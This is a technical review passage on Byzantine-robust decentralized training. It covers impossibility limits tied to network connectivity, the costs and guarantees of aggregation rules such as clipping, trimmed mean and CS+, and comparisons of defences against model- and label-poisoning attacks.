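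A second family of conditions uses "reduced graphs". *BRIDGE* (2019), a method for decentralized training, defines a reduced graph by removing all Byzantine nodes and then up to f more incoming links from each honest node. The extra removals stand for honest messages that a node discards by mistake. *Finite-time Guarantees for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed State Estimation with Noisy Measurements* (2018) cites the result that, when each node holds a single number, simple repeated averaging can reach agreement if and only if no reduced graph contains two groups that are both cut off from outside messages.

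On a complete graph, this again gives a limit of one third. If f of 3f nodes are dishonest, the 2f honest nodes can form two groups of f. Each honest node then has f links to the other group, and removing those links disconnects the groups. With one more honest node, removing f links per node can no longer disconnect the honest nodes.

### No method can be exact

In training, the nodes have to agree on a good model, not just any model. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, proved that trimming on a (2F + 1)-robust network still produces agreement when nodes take gradient steps. They worked with a single parameter and bowl-shaped error functions. They also proved that no method that trains exactly can resist even one attacker.

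The attacker chooses a target value and adds up the slopes of all the honest nodes' error functions at that point. It then invents an error function whose slope there cancels the sum, and follows the protocol as if this function were real. The target is now the best value for the whole network, so any method that finds the true optimum when everyone is honest will find the target instead. No check can expose the attacker, because an honest node could have had the same function.

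"Tolerating" attackers must therefore mean something weaker. Sundaram and Gharesifard guarantee that the honest nodes end up within the range of their individual best values. Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, find that the number of honest nodes whose data is guaranteed a meaningful weight is at most the number of honest nodes minus f. With ten honest nodes and three attackers, that maximum is seven. Exact results become possible again when the nodes' data overlap enough, for example when several nodes hold the same function.

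Staying within the honest range becomes much harder with many parameters. Vaidya and Garg require the result to be a weighted average of the honest nodes' vectors, with no negative weights. In their example, the honest vectors are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Agreeing on each entry separately could produce (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which is within range in every entry. But it isn't a weighted average of the three vectors, because its entries add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

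Every extra dimension requires more nodes. Suppose that three nodes hold the corners of a triangle and any one of them might be Byzantine. The result must be acceptable whichever node turns out to be the attacker, so it must lie on all three sides at once, which no point does. For vectors with d entries, Vaidya (2013), in *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs*, proves that simple repeated averaging needs

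n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1

Protecting a small digit classifier with 100,000 parameters against one attacker would take 100,003 nodes, but training a useful model doesn't require such a strict guarantee. Gaucher and colleagues instead require that a method reduce the honest models' average squared distance from their starting mean. That criterion allows limits on dishonest neighbours that don't depend on the number of parameters.

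### Half the algebraic connectivity

Write b for the largest Byzantine weight of any honest node. If every link has weight 1, b is simply the largest number of Byzantine neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues proved that no guarantee stated through b and the μ2 of the honest nodes' network is possible unless

2b < μ2

For any method and any pair of values that breaks this condition, there is a network on which the method fails. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes both sides equally, so the choice of scale doesn't matter.

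The proof replaces the three nodes of the earlier argument with three cliques, where every node has k links to each of the other two cliques. One clique is entirely Byzantine, so each honest node has b = k Byzantine neighbours. The k links per node between the two honest cliques give μ2 = 2k, exactly at the limit. The attackers tell each honest clique that they agree with it, so neither can safely move towards the other.

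Adding honest neighbours inside the cliques doesn't help. With 100 nodes per clique and k = 1, every honest node has 100 honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour, yet no method works. The honest nodes are connected in the same way as the matched cliques on which trimming failed without an attacker.

On a complete graph, μ2 equals the number of honest nodes and b equals the number of Byzantine ones. The condition therefore requires more than twice as many honest nodes as Byzantine ones, which is the one-third limit. For ten honest nodes in a ring, μ2 is about 0.38. A single Byzantine neighbour makes 2b equal to 2, more than five times μ2, so the ring fails the condition.

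This doesn't prove that every such ring fails. A guarantee for all networks with b = 1 and μ2 of at least 0.38 would have to cover the three cliques with k = 1, where every method fails, but a guarantee that used some other property of the ring would not. Gaucher and colleagues make this point and note that other measures might allow more attackers on particular networks.

Some rings can be defended. Suppose ten honest nodes form a ring and one attacker is linked to all of them. Every node knows the network's layout and knows that there is at most one attacker. Each honest node sends its value to every other by three routes: clockwise, anticlockwise and through the attacker. Only the third copy can be false, so the receiver accepts the majority value. Every honest node ends up with the ten correct values and one value from the attacker. For each parameter, it drops the highest and lowest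 of the eleven values and averages the other nine. The squared error is then at most one ninth of the variance of the honest values, which matches the best worst-case error that Bareilles and colleagues give for a server with 11 nodes. But this method needs far more information and many more messages than ordinary gossip.

No guarantee based on μ2 could have covered the two tests in which Raynal and colleagues overwrote every honest model despite clipping. Both networks had b = 1, meaning one Byzantine neighbour. The honest part of their torus has μ2 = 2, exactly at the condition's limit, and the honest part of their dumbbell has a μ2 of about 0.35, below it.

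### What published methods guarantee

Gaucher and colleagues also found conditions under which particular methods work. They give each aggregation rule a number ρ that measures its worst-case error, and prove that the rule brings honest models closer to their mean whenever 2ρb < μ2. A rule with ρ = 1 would reach the limit. They found one, but it has to know which neighbours are Byzantine. Their best practical rule, a form of clipping, has ρ = 2, and whether any practical rule can reach ρ = 1 is an open question.

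They compare it with Farhadkhani and colleagues' nearest-neighbour averaging and with Wu and colleagues' 2023 method for removing outliers. The table shows each condition for a complete graph with 100 honest nodes, where the theoretical limit is 49 attackers. H is the number of honest nodes.

| Method | Sufficient condition | Attackers tolerated | Usable without knowing who they are? |
|---|---|---|---|
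| Ideal clipping (Gaucher and colleagues) | 2b < μ2 | 49 | No |
| Practical clipping (Gaucher and colleagues) | 4b < μ2 | 24 | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | 8b < μ2 | 12 | Yes |
| ClippedGossip, as reanalysed by Gaucher and colleagues | 8b < μ2 | 12 | No |
| Outlier removal (Wu and colleagues) | 8b√H ≤ μ2 | 1 | Yes |
| Trimming (Sundaram and Gharesifard) | (2F + 1)-robust network | 33 | Yes |
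| *BRIDGE* | Every reduced graph stays connected enough | 49 | Yes |

Practical clipping therefore tolerates just under one fifth of all nodes being dishonest on a complete graph. Trimming and BRIDGE appear to tolerate more, but their guarantees cover easier problems. The trimming result applies to a single parameter and guarantees only that the nodes agree on a value within the range of the honest nodes' values. BRIDGE assumes all nodes hold the same kind of data. The original proof for ClippedGossip has a stricter condition than the one in the table.

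The number of Byzantine neighbours a method can tolerate falls quickly in sparser networks. In the two-group network on which Gaucher and colleagues compared attacks, each honest node had eight links to the other group, which gives μ2 = 16. The theoretical limit is then seven Byzantine neighbours per node. Practical clipping is guaranteed to tolerate three and nearest-neighbour averaging one, while outlier removal has no guarantee even for one. Unlike the ring, this network has the same shape as the honest part of the three cliques in the impossibility proof, so the proof applies directly when each node has eight Byzantine neighbours.

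A method can meet its condition and still give an inaccurate result, because the condition guarantees that one round of averaging reduces the error, but attackers can shift the honest mean a little in every round. On the complete graph with 100 honest nodes, Gaucher and colleagues' formula limits the total squared shift under practical clipping to 0.16 times the initial honest variance with two attackers, 3 times with ten, and about 2,350 times with 24. These are upper bounds and the real damage may be far smaller, but near the threshold the bound barely restricts where the honest nodes will end up.

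Late messages also reduce the number of attackers a method can tolerate. If honest nodes wait for every neighbour, a Byzantine node can stop training by sending nothing. If they go ahead without the slowest messages, they may leave out honest ones. In the simplest analysis by Gaucher and colleagues, this doubles ρ, so practical clipping is guaranteed to tolerate only 12 attackers on the complete graph instead of 24.

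In simulations by He and colleagues, the error of ClippedGossip rose almost in proportion to the ratio in its convergence condition, δ_max/γ², where δ_max is the Byzantine weight and γ measures connectivity. Neither quantity predicted the error on its own.

### What extra links buy

Adding links between honest nodes raises μ2, but the first few may not raise it enough. The next table starts with ten honest nodes in a ring and links each one to progressively more of its nearest nodes. All links have weight 1, and the last column counts only messages between honest nodes.

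| Honest neighbours per node | μ2 | Byzantine neighbours, theoretical limit | Byzantine neighbours, practical clipping | Messages per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 4.38 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 80 |
| 9 (complete) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 90 |

Doubling the traffic from 20 to 40 messages provides no guarantee, but tripling it to 60 guarantees tolerance of one Byzantine neighbour per node with practical clipping.

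In large networks, links to randomly chosen nodes provide more tolerance per link because they connect distant regions. If every honest node has d random honest neighbours, μ2 is close to d − 2√(d − 1), regardless of the number of nodes. With d = 20, μ2 is about 11.3, which is enough to tolerate five Byzantine neighbours per honest node in theory and two with practical clipping. For 1,000 honest nodes, this takes 20,000 messages per round, about 2% of what a complete network needs. The complete network tolerates many more attackers (249 with practical clipping), so the random network is enough only if each honest node has few Byzantine neighbours.

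Trimming needs a similar number of links. Zhang and colleagues proved that a large random network becomes r-robust once the probability of a link between any two nodes passes roughly

(ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n)/n

For 1,000 nodes, the formula gives an average of about 7 neighbours per node for the network to be connected, 11 to tolerate one Byzantine neighbour per node, and 15 to tolerate two. Designers who can choose every link may need fewer. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) gives a way to build networks with the highest possible robustness from the fewest links.

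A new link helps only if it joins two honest nodes, and honest nodes can't tell such links from links to attackers. A link to an attacker can raise b by 1, and μ2 must then be 2 higher to meet the theoretical condition, or 4 higher for practical clipping.

Checking whether a network is safe is also hard. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for r of 2 or more, so no known method is fast on every large network. Computing μ2 is quick, but the theorem uses the μ2 of the honest nodes alone, and nobody knows in advance which nodes those are. A network can meet the condition when its attackers are spread out but fail it when they occupy the nodes that connect its parts.

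## How can a node defend itself using only its neighbours' messages?

A node can drop the most extreme values it receives, reject models that are too far from its own or perform badly on its data, or limit how far each neighbour can move its model. These defences need no extra messages and usually little computation. Their shared weakness is that a poisoned model can look just like an honest one trained on different data. On sparse networks, the best results so far come from rules that use every neighbour's model but limit how much each can change the node's own.

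### The main rules and their costs

Suppose a node has m neighbours with equal weights, at most b of them are Byzantine, and each model has d parameters.

The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. The node sorts the m + 1 values it has for that parameter, including its own, drops the b highest and the b lowest, and averages the rest:

new value = (sum of the remaining values) / (m + 1 − 2b)

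The median keeps only the middle value for each parameter. BRIDGE, a 2019 method for decentralized training, uses rules of this kind. The geometric median instead treats each model as a single point and finds the point v with the smallest total distance to all of them, Σ_j ‖v − y_j‖. A distant model pulls v no harder than a near one, so an attacker gains little by sending an extreme message.

MOZI, which Shangwei Guo and colleagues introduced in 2020 and later renamed UBAR, filters whole models in two stages. The node first keeps the models closest to its own, as many as it expects to have honest neighbours. It then runs each of these on a batch of its own data and keeps those whose error is no higher than its own model's. If none pass, it keeps the one with the lowest error. Its new model is

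a x_i + (1 − a) × (average of the models that passed) − η g_i

where a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. BALANCE, the 2024 defence that failed against well-placed attackers, filters by distance alone.

ClippedGossip keeps every neighbour but shortens large differences. The node computes

x_i = y_i + Σ_j W_ij clip(y_j − y_i, τ)

where clip(z, τ) leaves z alone if its length is at most τ and otherwise shrinks it to length τ. This τ is the clipping length, which many papers call the clipping radius.

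Nearest-neighbour averaging also starts from the differences y_j − y_i, but it discards the b longest and uses the rest unchanged. CS+, the practical clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues, keeps all the differences and clips them to the length of the 2b-th longest. With ten neighbours and b = 2, the node shortens the three longest differences to the length of the fourth.

Using 2b prevents attackers from raising the clipping length beyond what the disagreement among honest nodes allows. At most b of the 2b longest differences come from attackers, so at least b honest differences are at least as long as the clipping length. If all the honest neighbours agree with the node, the clipping length is zero and the attackers have no effect.

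| Rule | Extra work per round | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Sort m + 1 values for each of the d parameters | b |
| Median | The same | Nothing |
| Geometric median | Several passes over all the models | The number of passes |
| MOZI | m distances, then a test of each remaining model on a batch of data | The expected number of honest neighbours, and a |
| BALANCE | m distances | The distance limit and how fast it shrinks |
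| ClippedGossip | m distances | The clipping length |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | m distances and one sort of m numbers | b |
| CS+ | m distances and one sort of m numbers | b |

Computing the distance to one neighbour's model takes about one operation per parameter, so checking ten neighbours takes about a million operations for a model with 100,000 parameters. A training step on 32 examples takes roughly ten million operations in a simple network, so distance checks add little. But if five models reach MOZI's second stage, testing them takes about 16 million operations, more than the training step.

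### One node, one honest neighbour and one attacker

In the earlier state-override example, a node at 2 had an honest neighbour at 4 and a Byzantine neighbour that sent −6. All three values had weights of 1/3, so plain averaging moved the node to 0. With a clipping length of 1, the node shortens the honest difference from +2 to +1 and the attacker's from −8 to −1. These add up to zero, so the node stays at 2. The attacker can no longer override the node's state, but it still stops the node from moving towards its honest neighbour.

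No other clipping length does better in this example. At any length up to 2, the two clipped differences cancel, and above 2 the attacker influences the node more than the honest neighbour does. The node needs more than one honest neighbour to make progress. With two honest neighbours at 4, weights of 1/4 and a clipping length of 1, it moves to 2.25.

An attacker can also send a less extreme message. The table shows the node's new value when the attacker sends −6 or 0.5, with b = 1 for the rules that need it. If a rule discards a difference, the node adds that neighbour's weight to its own.

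| Rule | Attacker sends −6 | Attacker sends 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 | 2.17 |
| Trimmed mean or median | 2 | 2 |
| Clipping with length 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | 2.67 | 1.5 |
| CS+ | 2 | 2 |

Nearest-neighbour averaging gives the best result against −6, because it discards that message and uses the honest neighbour's model. But an attacker's message of 0.5 is closer to the node than the honest neighbour's 4, so the rule discards the honest model and uses the attacker's. A message just above 0 does the most damage, because the node then adds almost −2, before weighting, instead of +2. The error is nearly 4, or twice the honest difference. Squaring that ratio gives 4, the worst-case constant ρ that Gaucher and colleagues prove for this rule. With CS+, the error in this example is never more than 2, whatever the attacker sends.

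### Why differences work better than robust averages

The median does as well as CS+ for this single node, but it has a drawback when honest nodes rely on each other to pass information along.

If each node takes the median of its own value and its neighbours', an honest node's value can be lost even without an attacker. Suppose three honest nodes in a line, A, B and C, hold 0, 0 and 9. A and B both stay at 0, since B's median is taken over 0, 0 and 9. C has only its own 9 and B's 0, so it moves to 4.5, then 2.25, and so on towards 0. All three nodes therefore converge to 0, although the average of their starting values is 3.

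Now suppose the nodes clip differences to length 1, with weights of 1/3. In the first round B rises by 1/3 and C falls by 1/3, so the average is still 3. The changes on each link cancel in every later round too, and all three nodes approach 3. Clipping slows this down, and C needs 16 rounds to come within 1 of B.

The difference between two neighbours has the same size from both ends but opposite signs. If they give each other equal weights and use the same clipping length, they move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so clipping preserves the average. Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026) prove in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* that this cancellation is exact even when nodes clip honest messages. It is only approximate in ClippedGossip and CS+, where each node chooses its own clipping length. An attacker's messages can still shift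 the average because no honest node makes an opposite move to cancel their effect.

Gaucher and colleagues base their framework on this idea. Each node applies a robust rule to the differences between its neighbours' models and its own, then moves its model by a fixed fraction of the result. They argue that robustly averaging the models themselves gives a biased estimate on a sparse network, because the average over a node's neighbourhood differs from the average over the whole network. That bias matters less when all nodes hold the same kind of data, since their models then differ less.

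Using differences also lets a node rely on the one model it can trust, its own. This helped in tests by He and colleagues on the ring of five honest nodes with the same kind of data, where clipping withstood the dissensus attack. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood it when each node had two Byzantine neighbours, but both always failed once one node had a third. The tests favoured clipping, though, because when all nodes have the same kind of data, a node can learn well even if it gives its neighbours' models little weight.

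### What the ClippedGossip theorem guarantees

The convergence proof for ClippedGossip starts with a single round of averaging. Let D be the honest nodes' typical distance from their mean, γ the spectral gap of their network and δ_max the largest Byzantine weight. With the right clipping length, He and colleagues prove that the typical distance from the old mean falls to at most

(1 − γ + c√δ_max) D

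and that the mean itself moves by at most c√δ_max D, where c is a constant. Honest averaging removes a share γ of the disagreement, and the attack puts back up to c√δ_max. The distance is only sure to shrink if c√δ_max is smaller than γ, which is why the theorem requires δ_max to be small compared with γ².

For training, the theorem assumes that the honest nodes' network is connected, that gradients change smoothly, and that both gradient noise σ and heterogeneity ζ are limited. It then bounds the average squared gradient at the honest mean by

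δ_max ζ²/γ² + ε

up to constants, after a number of rounds of order

(σ²/ε²)(1/n + δ_max) + ζ/(γ ε^(3/2)) + σ^(2/3)/(γ^(2/3) ε^(4/3)) + 1/(γ ε)

More rounds make ε as small as desired, but the first part of the bound remains. Its form follows from a rough calculation. In each round, differences in the nodes' data pull their models apart by about ηζ, where η is the learning rate, and this builds up to a distance of about ηζ/γ despite averaging. The attackers can then shift the mean by about √δ_max × ηζ/γ per round, while honest training moves it by η times the gradient. Progress can stall when these are equal, at a gradient of about √δ_max ζ/γ. Squaring this gives the first part of the bound.

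If all honest nodes hold the same kind of data, ζ is zero and so is this permanent error. The theorem also shows that the honest nodes' squared consensus distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds, so they end up agreeing. However, the attackers can influence which model the honest nodes agree on.

The proof also needs momentum. Instead of using each new gradient g directly, a node keeps a running average

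m ← (1 − α)m + αg

and takes its training step along m. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and A Little Is Enough hides its bias in that noise. Averaging over many rounds removes most of the noise but not a bias that always points the same way. With α = 0.1, and noise that is independent from round to round, the standard deviation falls to about 23% of its original value. This is how σ stays out of the permanent error. Momentum helps even without attackers, because the resulting guarantee needs fewer rounds than the one by Koloskova and colleagues when gradients are noisy and the target is strict.

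### Choosing the clipping length

The theorem's clipping length depends on which neighbours are honest. In the form that Gaucher and colleagues give, its square is

τ² = (1/δ_i) Σ_j W_ij ‖y_j − y_i‖²

where the sum runs over honest neighbours only. For the node at 2 with an honest neighbour at 4, this gives τ = 2. If the node can't tell who is honest and includes the attacker's −6 in the sum, it gets about 8.2. Neither difference is that long, so the node clips nothing and the attacker moves it all the way to 0. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) also treats this clipping length as impossible to implement.

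He and colleagues therefore suggest that, in practice, the node sort its neighbours by distance, leave out the furthest ones up to a total weight of δ_max, and compute the clipping length from the rest. The node no longer has to identify the attackers, but it still needs an estimate of their total weight.

A fixed clipping length is simpler, and it worked in the original tests. He and colleagues tried lengths from 0.1 to 10 on two groups of five honest nodes, with one attacker attached to each group, and found similar accuracy throughout. Their attackers flipped bits, flipped labels or used the A Little Is Enough attack. The state-override attack later defeated a fixed length of 1 completely on two small networks, so the choice of length matters more than it appeared to in those tests.

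*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) illustrates the problem with a counterexample, stated for a server. Suppose all the honest inputs are 0 and the attackers send values of half the clipping length. The rule clips nothing, so its output moves away from 0 even though the honest nodes agree. A clipping length of zero would prevent this, but *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) points out that the node would then learn nothing from its neighbours.

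CS+ adapts its clipping length without knowing who is honest, but the wrong value of b can undo its protection. If a node with ten neighbours sets b = 1, the second-longest difference becomes the clipping length. Two attackers can then send extreme messages, and the node will clip neither effectively. If the node sets b = 5 to be safe, the shortest difference becomes the clipping length. A single attacker can then send the node's own model back to it, which reduces the clipping length to zero and stops the node from learning anything from its neighbours.

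### Honest neighbours mistaken for attackers

A defence can damage training even when nobody attacks. In 2022, He and colleagues showed this on a dumbbell network, in which a single link joined two groups of ten honest nodes. One group held images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9, so each could learn the missing digits only through that link.

With the geometric median, the trimmed mean or MOZI, accuracy stopped near 50%, about what a model can score if it can classify only half the digits. Clipping did as well as plain averaging. When both groups held all ten digits, every method reached good accuracy, so the earlier drop came from how the rules treated models trained on different digits.

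The node at the end of the link, for example, has ten models from its own group, including its own, and one from the other group. A trimmed mean that drops even one value from each end usually drops the outside model's value, because it is often the most extreme. The geometric median stays near the ten close models and barely moves towards the distant one, and MOZI's distance filter removes the outside model before testing its loss. Clipping shortens the outside model's difference but still moves the node a little towards it in every round, and these moves add up over hundreds of rounds.

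The experimenters then tried two remedies. In bucketing, a node randomly pairs the models it receives, averages each pair and applies its usual rule to the averages, which makes unusual models less extreme. Bucketing lifted the trimmed mean above 50%, though still below clipping. It improved the geometric median by only about one percentage point and MOZI hardly at all. Adding a second link between the groups raised the spectral gap from 0.015 to 0.029 and made clipping and plain averaging faster, but the other three rules stayed at 50%. All the rules exceeded 50% only when both remedies were used.

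Good accuracy within each group can also hide disagreement between the groups. He and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 using the same kind of dumbbell, but with the same mix of images in both groups. With the geometric median or trimmed mean, the average model within each group was more than 80% accurate, but the average of all 20 models was less than 30% accurate because the groups had found different solutions. With clipping, the overall average did at least as well as either group's.

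These results make a strong case against outlier removal on networks where only a few links connect different groups. Clipping accepts a limited pull from any neighbour, but the results don't show that it can tell an honest neighbour with a very different model from an attacker. The state-override attack used this limited pull to take over nodes in the 2023 dumbbell test. A node has to accept updates from very different models to learn from the other group, and doing so can let an attacker mislead it.

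The rules' results differed less on better-connected networks. In tests with two attackers on a torus and on a random small-world network, where most links are local and a few are long, clipping did best and the geometric median came second. He et al. recommend clipping for general use because the geometric median fails on the dumbbell network.

### How CS+ compares with its rivals

CS+, a new clipping rule, resisted every attack in the 2025 comparison by Gaucher and colleagues. Nearest-neighbour averaging, ClippedGossip and IOS (the outlier-removal method of Wu and colleagues) were also tested, and the spectral heterogeneity attack degraded all three more than it degraded CS+.

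Gaucher and colleagues also tested the defence separately from training, using the same two-group network but having nodes only average fixed vectors. One entry of the vectors started near +5 in one group and near −5 in the other, which gave the attackers the same split to exploit. The researchers ran each averaging test with six random seeds and measured the error after 100 rounds.

The methods failed in roughly the order that the theory predicts. Nearest-neighbour averaging, for example, broke down before the number of attackers reached the limit that applies to every method. Each training run used only one seed, so this agreement with the theory makes the ranking more credible. The comparison also covered random networks and CIFAR-10, with small convolutional networks as the models. It did not include the trimmed mean, the median, MOZI or BALANCE.

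All four methods used momentum, including IOS, whose original version did not explicitly include it. This makes the comparison fairer, because differences in the results come from how nodes combine models.

Nodes can also reduce the attackers' influence by exchanging models several times between training steps. Let h be μ2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the honest nodes' Laplacian, and let s be 4b/μ2, the Byzantine weight as a share of what CS+ is guaranteed to tolerate. With one exchange per training step, the permanent error in Gaucher and colleagues' bound is of the order of

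ζ²/(h²(1 − s)²)

With about 1/(h(1 − s)) exchanges, it falls to the order of

sζ²/(h(1 − s))

For h = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the factor multiplying ζ² drops from 400 to 10. Both figures come from upper bounds that omit constants, so the real gain could be quite different. Each step also needs roughly 20 exchanges, which raises traffic about twentyfold and removes much of the reason for using a sparse network.

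### Finding the attackers first

Most robust rules leave some permanent error because they keep limiting honest messages and letting through part of the poisoned ones. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this error by identifying the attackers and then training without them.

DRSGD-ByMI has three phases. The nodes first train with an existing robust method, such as clipping, until their models are close together. In the second phase, each node splits a reserved part of its data in half, computes a gradient on each half and sends both to its neighbours. Each node uses the two gradients it receives from a neighbour to score that neighbour, and stops accepting messages from those with suspicious scores. The score threshold limits the expected share of honest nodes among those a node cuts off. In the last phase,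 the remaining nodes train without a robust rule, using a correction for links that now work in only one direction.

If detection succeeds, the theorem gives convergence at a rate of order 1/√(nK), where n is the number of honest nodes and K is the number of rounds. This order is the best possible even without attackers, and no permanent error remains.

The result assumes that all honest nodes draw data from the same distribution and that every Byzantine node draws from a different one. The guarantee therefore wouldn't apply to the dumbbell with divided digits, where honest nodes with unfamiliar data are hardest to tell from attackers. Detection also happens only once, so an attacker that behaves honestly until the last phase would keep its links, and its neighbours would then average in its updates without filtering. Given these limits, the theorem does not contradict the impossibility results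 for attackers who can imitate honest nodes with unusual data.

### New test results from 2026

Two defences published in 2026 reportedly perform much better than older methods, but neither was tested against state-override or spectral heterogeneity, and both tests used small image classifiers.

GT-PD-L, which Dezhboro and colleagues published in April, combines clipping with gradient tracking. In gradient tracking, each node keeps a running estimate of the whole network's average gradient and exchanges it with its neighbours along with its model. This lets nodes train accurately on different data, but attackers can poison the estimates as well as the models. In standard gradient tracking, errors in the estimate do not decay, so small manipulations can add up without limit. GT-PD-L keeps only 90% of the old estimate each round, so if the attackers can shift the average estimate by at most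 one unit per round, the accumulated error stays below nine units.

The nodes clip both messages and drop links at random, and they are more likely to drop a link to a neighbour whose messages look unusual. When they drop a link, the node at each end adds that link's weight to the weight it gives its own values, so the honest nodes' average doesn't change.

The test used 20 nodes, each with four neighbours. Four of the nodes were attackers, and the honest nodes held uneven mixes of the MNIST digits. The model was a linear classifier, which is simpler than a neural network and fits the theorem's assumption that the error has a single minimum. The table shows accuracy after 30 epochs. In the sign-flip attack, attackers send a scaled copy of the honest mean with its sign reversed.

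| Attack | Trimmed mean | GT-PD, without forgetting | GT-PD-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | 82.6% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| A Little Is Enough | 84.0% | 5.9% | 88.3% |
| Inner product manipulation | 84.6% | 84.2% | 86.7% |

Forgetting made almost no difference against sign flips but was essential against the A Little Is Enough attack. Dropping suspicious links failed against that attack, so the protection came from clipping and forgetting. On average, honest nodes kept their links to attackers 33% of the time and their links to each other only 21% of the time, because the poisoned messages looked more normal than the honest ones.

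GT-PD-L's lead of two to four percentage points over the trimmed mean is modest evidence, since the trimmed mean was already one of the weaker rules on sparse networks in 2022. Dezhboro and colleagues did not compare GT-PD-L with ClippedGossip or CS+. Their experiment also used more Byzantine weight than their theorem allows, so the proof does not explain the result.

*FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents the other defence and tests it on 100 nodes in a ring, 33 of them Byzantine, with radio links that add random noise to every model. Unlike in ordinary gossip averaging, the nodes take turns, and each starts from the latest models of the 66 nodes before it, so at least 33 of those models are honest.

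A node first compares each model with the parameter-by-parameter median and rejects any whose deviation is concentrated in a few parameters. It measures this by dividing the model's largest deviation by its typical one. Random noise across the MNIST model's roughly 90,000 parameters gives a ratio close to 5. Changing a single parameter can raise the ratio to 300, and the node rejects any model above about 12. It then tests the remaining models on its own data and averages the 33 with the lowest error, which also reduces the noise.

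Sinha and colleagues compared FedSharp with Basil, an older method for ring networks in which each node continues training from the best of the last ten models.

| | FedSharp | Basil |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5–94.9% | 29.4–38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.8–48.8% | 10.0–30.5% |

The ranges cover two attacks, each with even and uneven data. In one, Byzantine nodes sent random vectors, and in the other, they sent the honest mean with a large change to one parameter.

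Much of the gap has little to do with the attackers. When attackers sent random vectors, Basil rejected every poisoned model. Its accuracy still fell, much as it did with no attackers, because noise built up as models passed around the ring. FedSharp nodes also had 66 models to choose from instead of ten, and the results come from a single run. An attacker who knew the screening rule could pass the first check by spreading its change over many parameters, leaving only the test on local data to stop it.

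## Are defences still worth using if attackers can only corrupt their data?

Defences are sometimes not worth using. If attackers can only change the labels on their training examples, and honest nodes hold very different data, plain averaging can beat robust aggregation rules, which tend to discard unusual honest models. Defences are still worth using when honest nodes hold similar data, when attackers can invent whole examples, or when an attacker might be able to alter its messages.

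### What a data-only attacker can do

An attacker who can only corrupt training data can use data poisoning but not model poisoning. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026), for example, 10 of 50 nodes change each example's label to the next of ten classes and then train normally.

An attacker that can only corrupt its data still averages its neighbours' models with the correct weights and sends the same model to all of them. It can't send inconsistent updates, lie about how many neighbours it has or delay a round by not sending its model. It also can't use the state-override, sandtrap or dissensus attacks, because each needs a message tailored to one victim. But it can still coordinate its false data with other attackers, occupy a good position in the network and continue the attack throughout training.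 It can also plant a backdoor, as the attackers did in Gabrielli and Tolomei's white-square tests.

An attacker that can only corrupt its data sends messages that are hard to tell apart from those of honest nodes, because it averages like everyone else and its model stays close to its neighbours' models. *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out that flipped labels can produce updates of ordinary size, which clipping does not catch.

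The attacker must also choose its data before training starts, which limits the harm it can do. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a setting with a server. It bounds how much the trained model's error can change when one honest training example changes, which limits how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data. With f attackers among n nodes, data poisoning adds an amount of order f/(n − f) to this bound, while Byzantine nodes can add an amount of order √(f/(n − 2f)) once they make up a third of the nodes. For 40 attackers among 100 nodes, these are 0.67 and 1.41, before constants. In the proof, the Byzantine nodes watch for the changed example and send a huge value when they notice it. A data-only attacker can't react like this, and the error function limits the size of its gradients.

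### How much damage a false label can do

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, turned that limit into an argument for plain averaging at a server. Take softmax regression, a simple classifier with one block of parameters per class. For an image with pixel values a, the gradient for class k is

a × (predicted probability of k − 1 if the label is k, or − 0 if not)

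Changing the label from 7 to 2 adds the vector a to the gradient for class 7 and subtracts it from the gradient for class 2. The total change has length √2‖a‖, whatever the model's parameters are. This limit does not apply to an attacker that can alter messages or make pixel values arbitrarily large.

Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned node's gradient and the honest average, and let ζ, the measure of heterogeneity, be the largest such distance for an honest node. Peng and colleagues prove that A is at most of the same order as ζ when each honest node holds a single class that no other honest node has and the images are of similar size. In that case, false labels make a node look roughly no more unusual than the most unusual honest node.

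Suppose ten nodes send gradients to a server, and only one of the nine honest nodes has images of sevens. For some parameter used to recognize sevens, that node's gradient is 9 and the other eight send 0, so the honest average is 1. The tenth node has false labels and sends v, which is zero or negative. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values always returns 0, because it throws away the 9. Plain averaging returns (9 + v)/10, which is closer to 1 for any v between −9 and 0. Trimming is better only when v is below −9. An attacker who can only corrupt data has to produce such a gradient through false labels, whereas a Byzantine node could simply send −9,000.

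Plain averaging generally leaves an error of order δ²A², where δ is the share of poisoned nodes and the error is a squared gradient that more training does not remove. No method that treats nodes alike can do better than order δ² times the smaller of A² and ζ². When A and ζ are of the same order, the bound for the trimmed mean is δ²ζ²/(1 − 2δ)². With 10% of nodes poisoned, the factors multiplying ζ² are close, at 0.010 for plain averaging and 0.016 for trimming, but with 40% poisoned they are 0.16 and 4.

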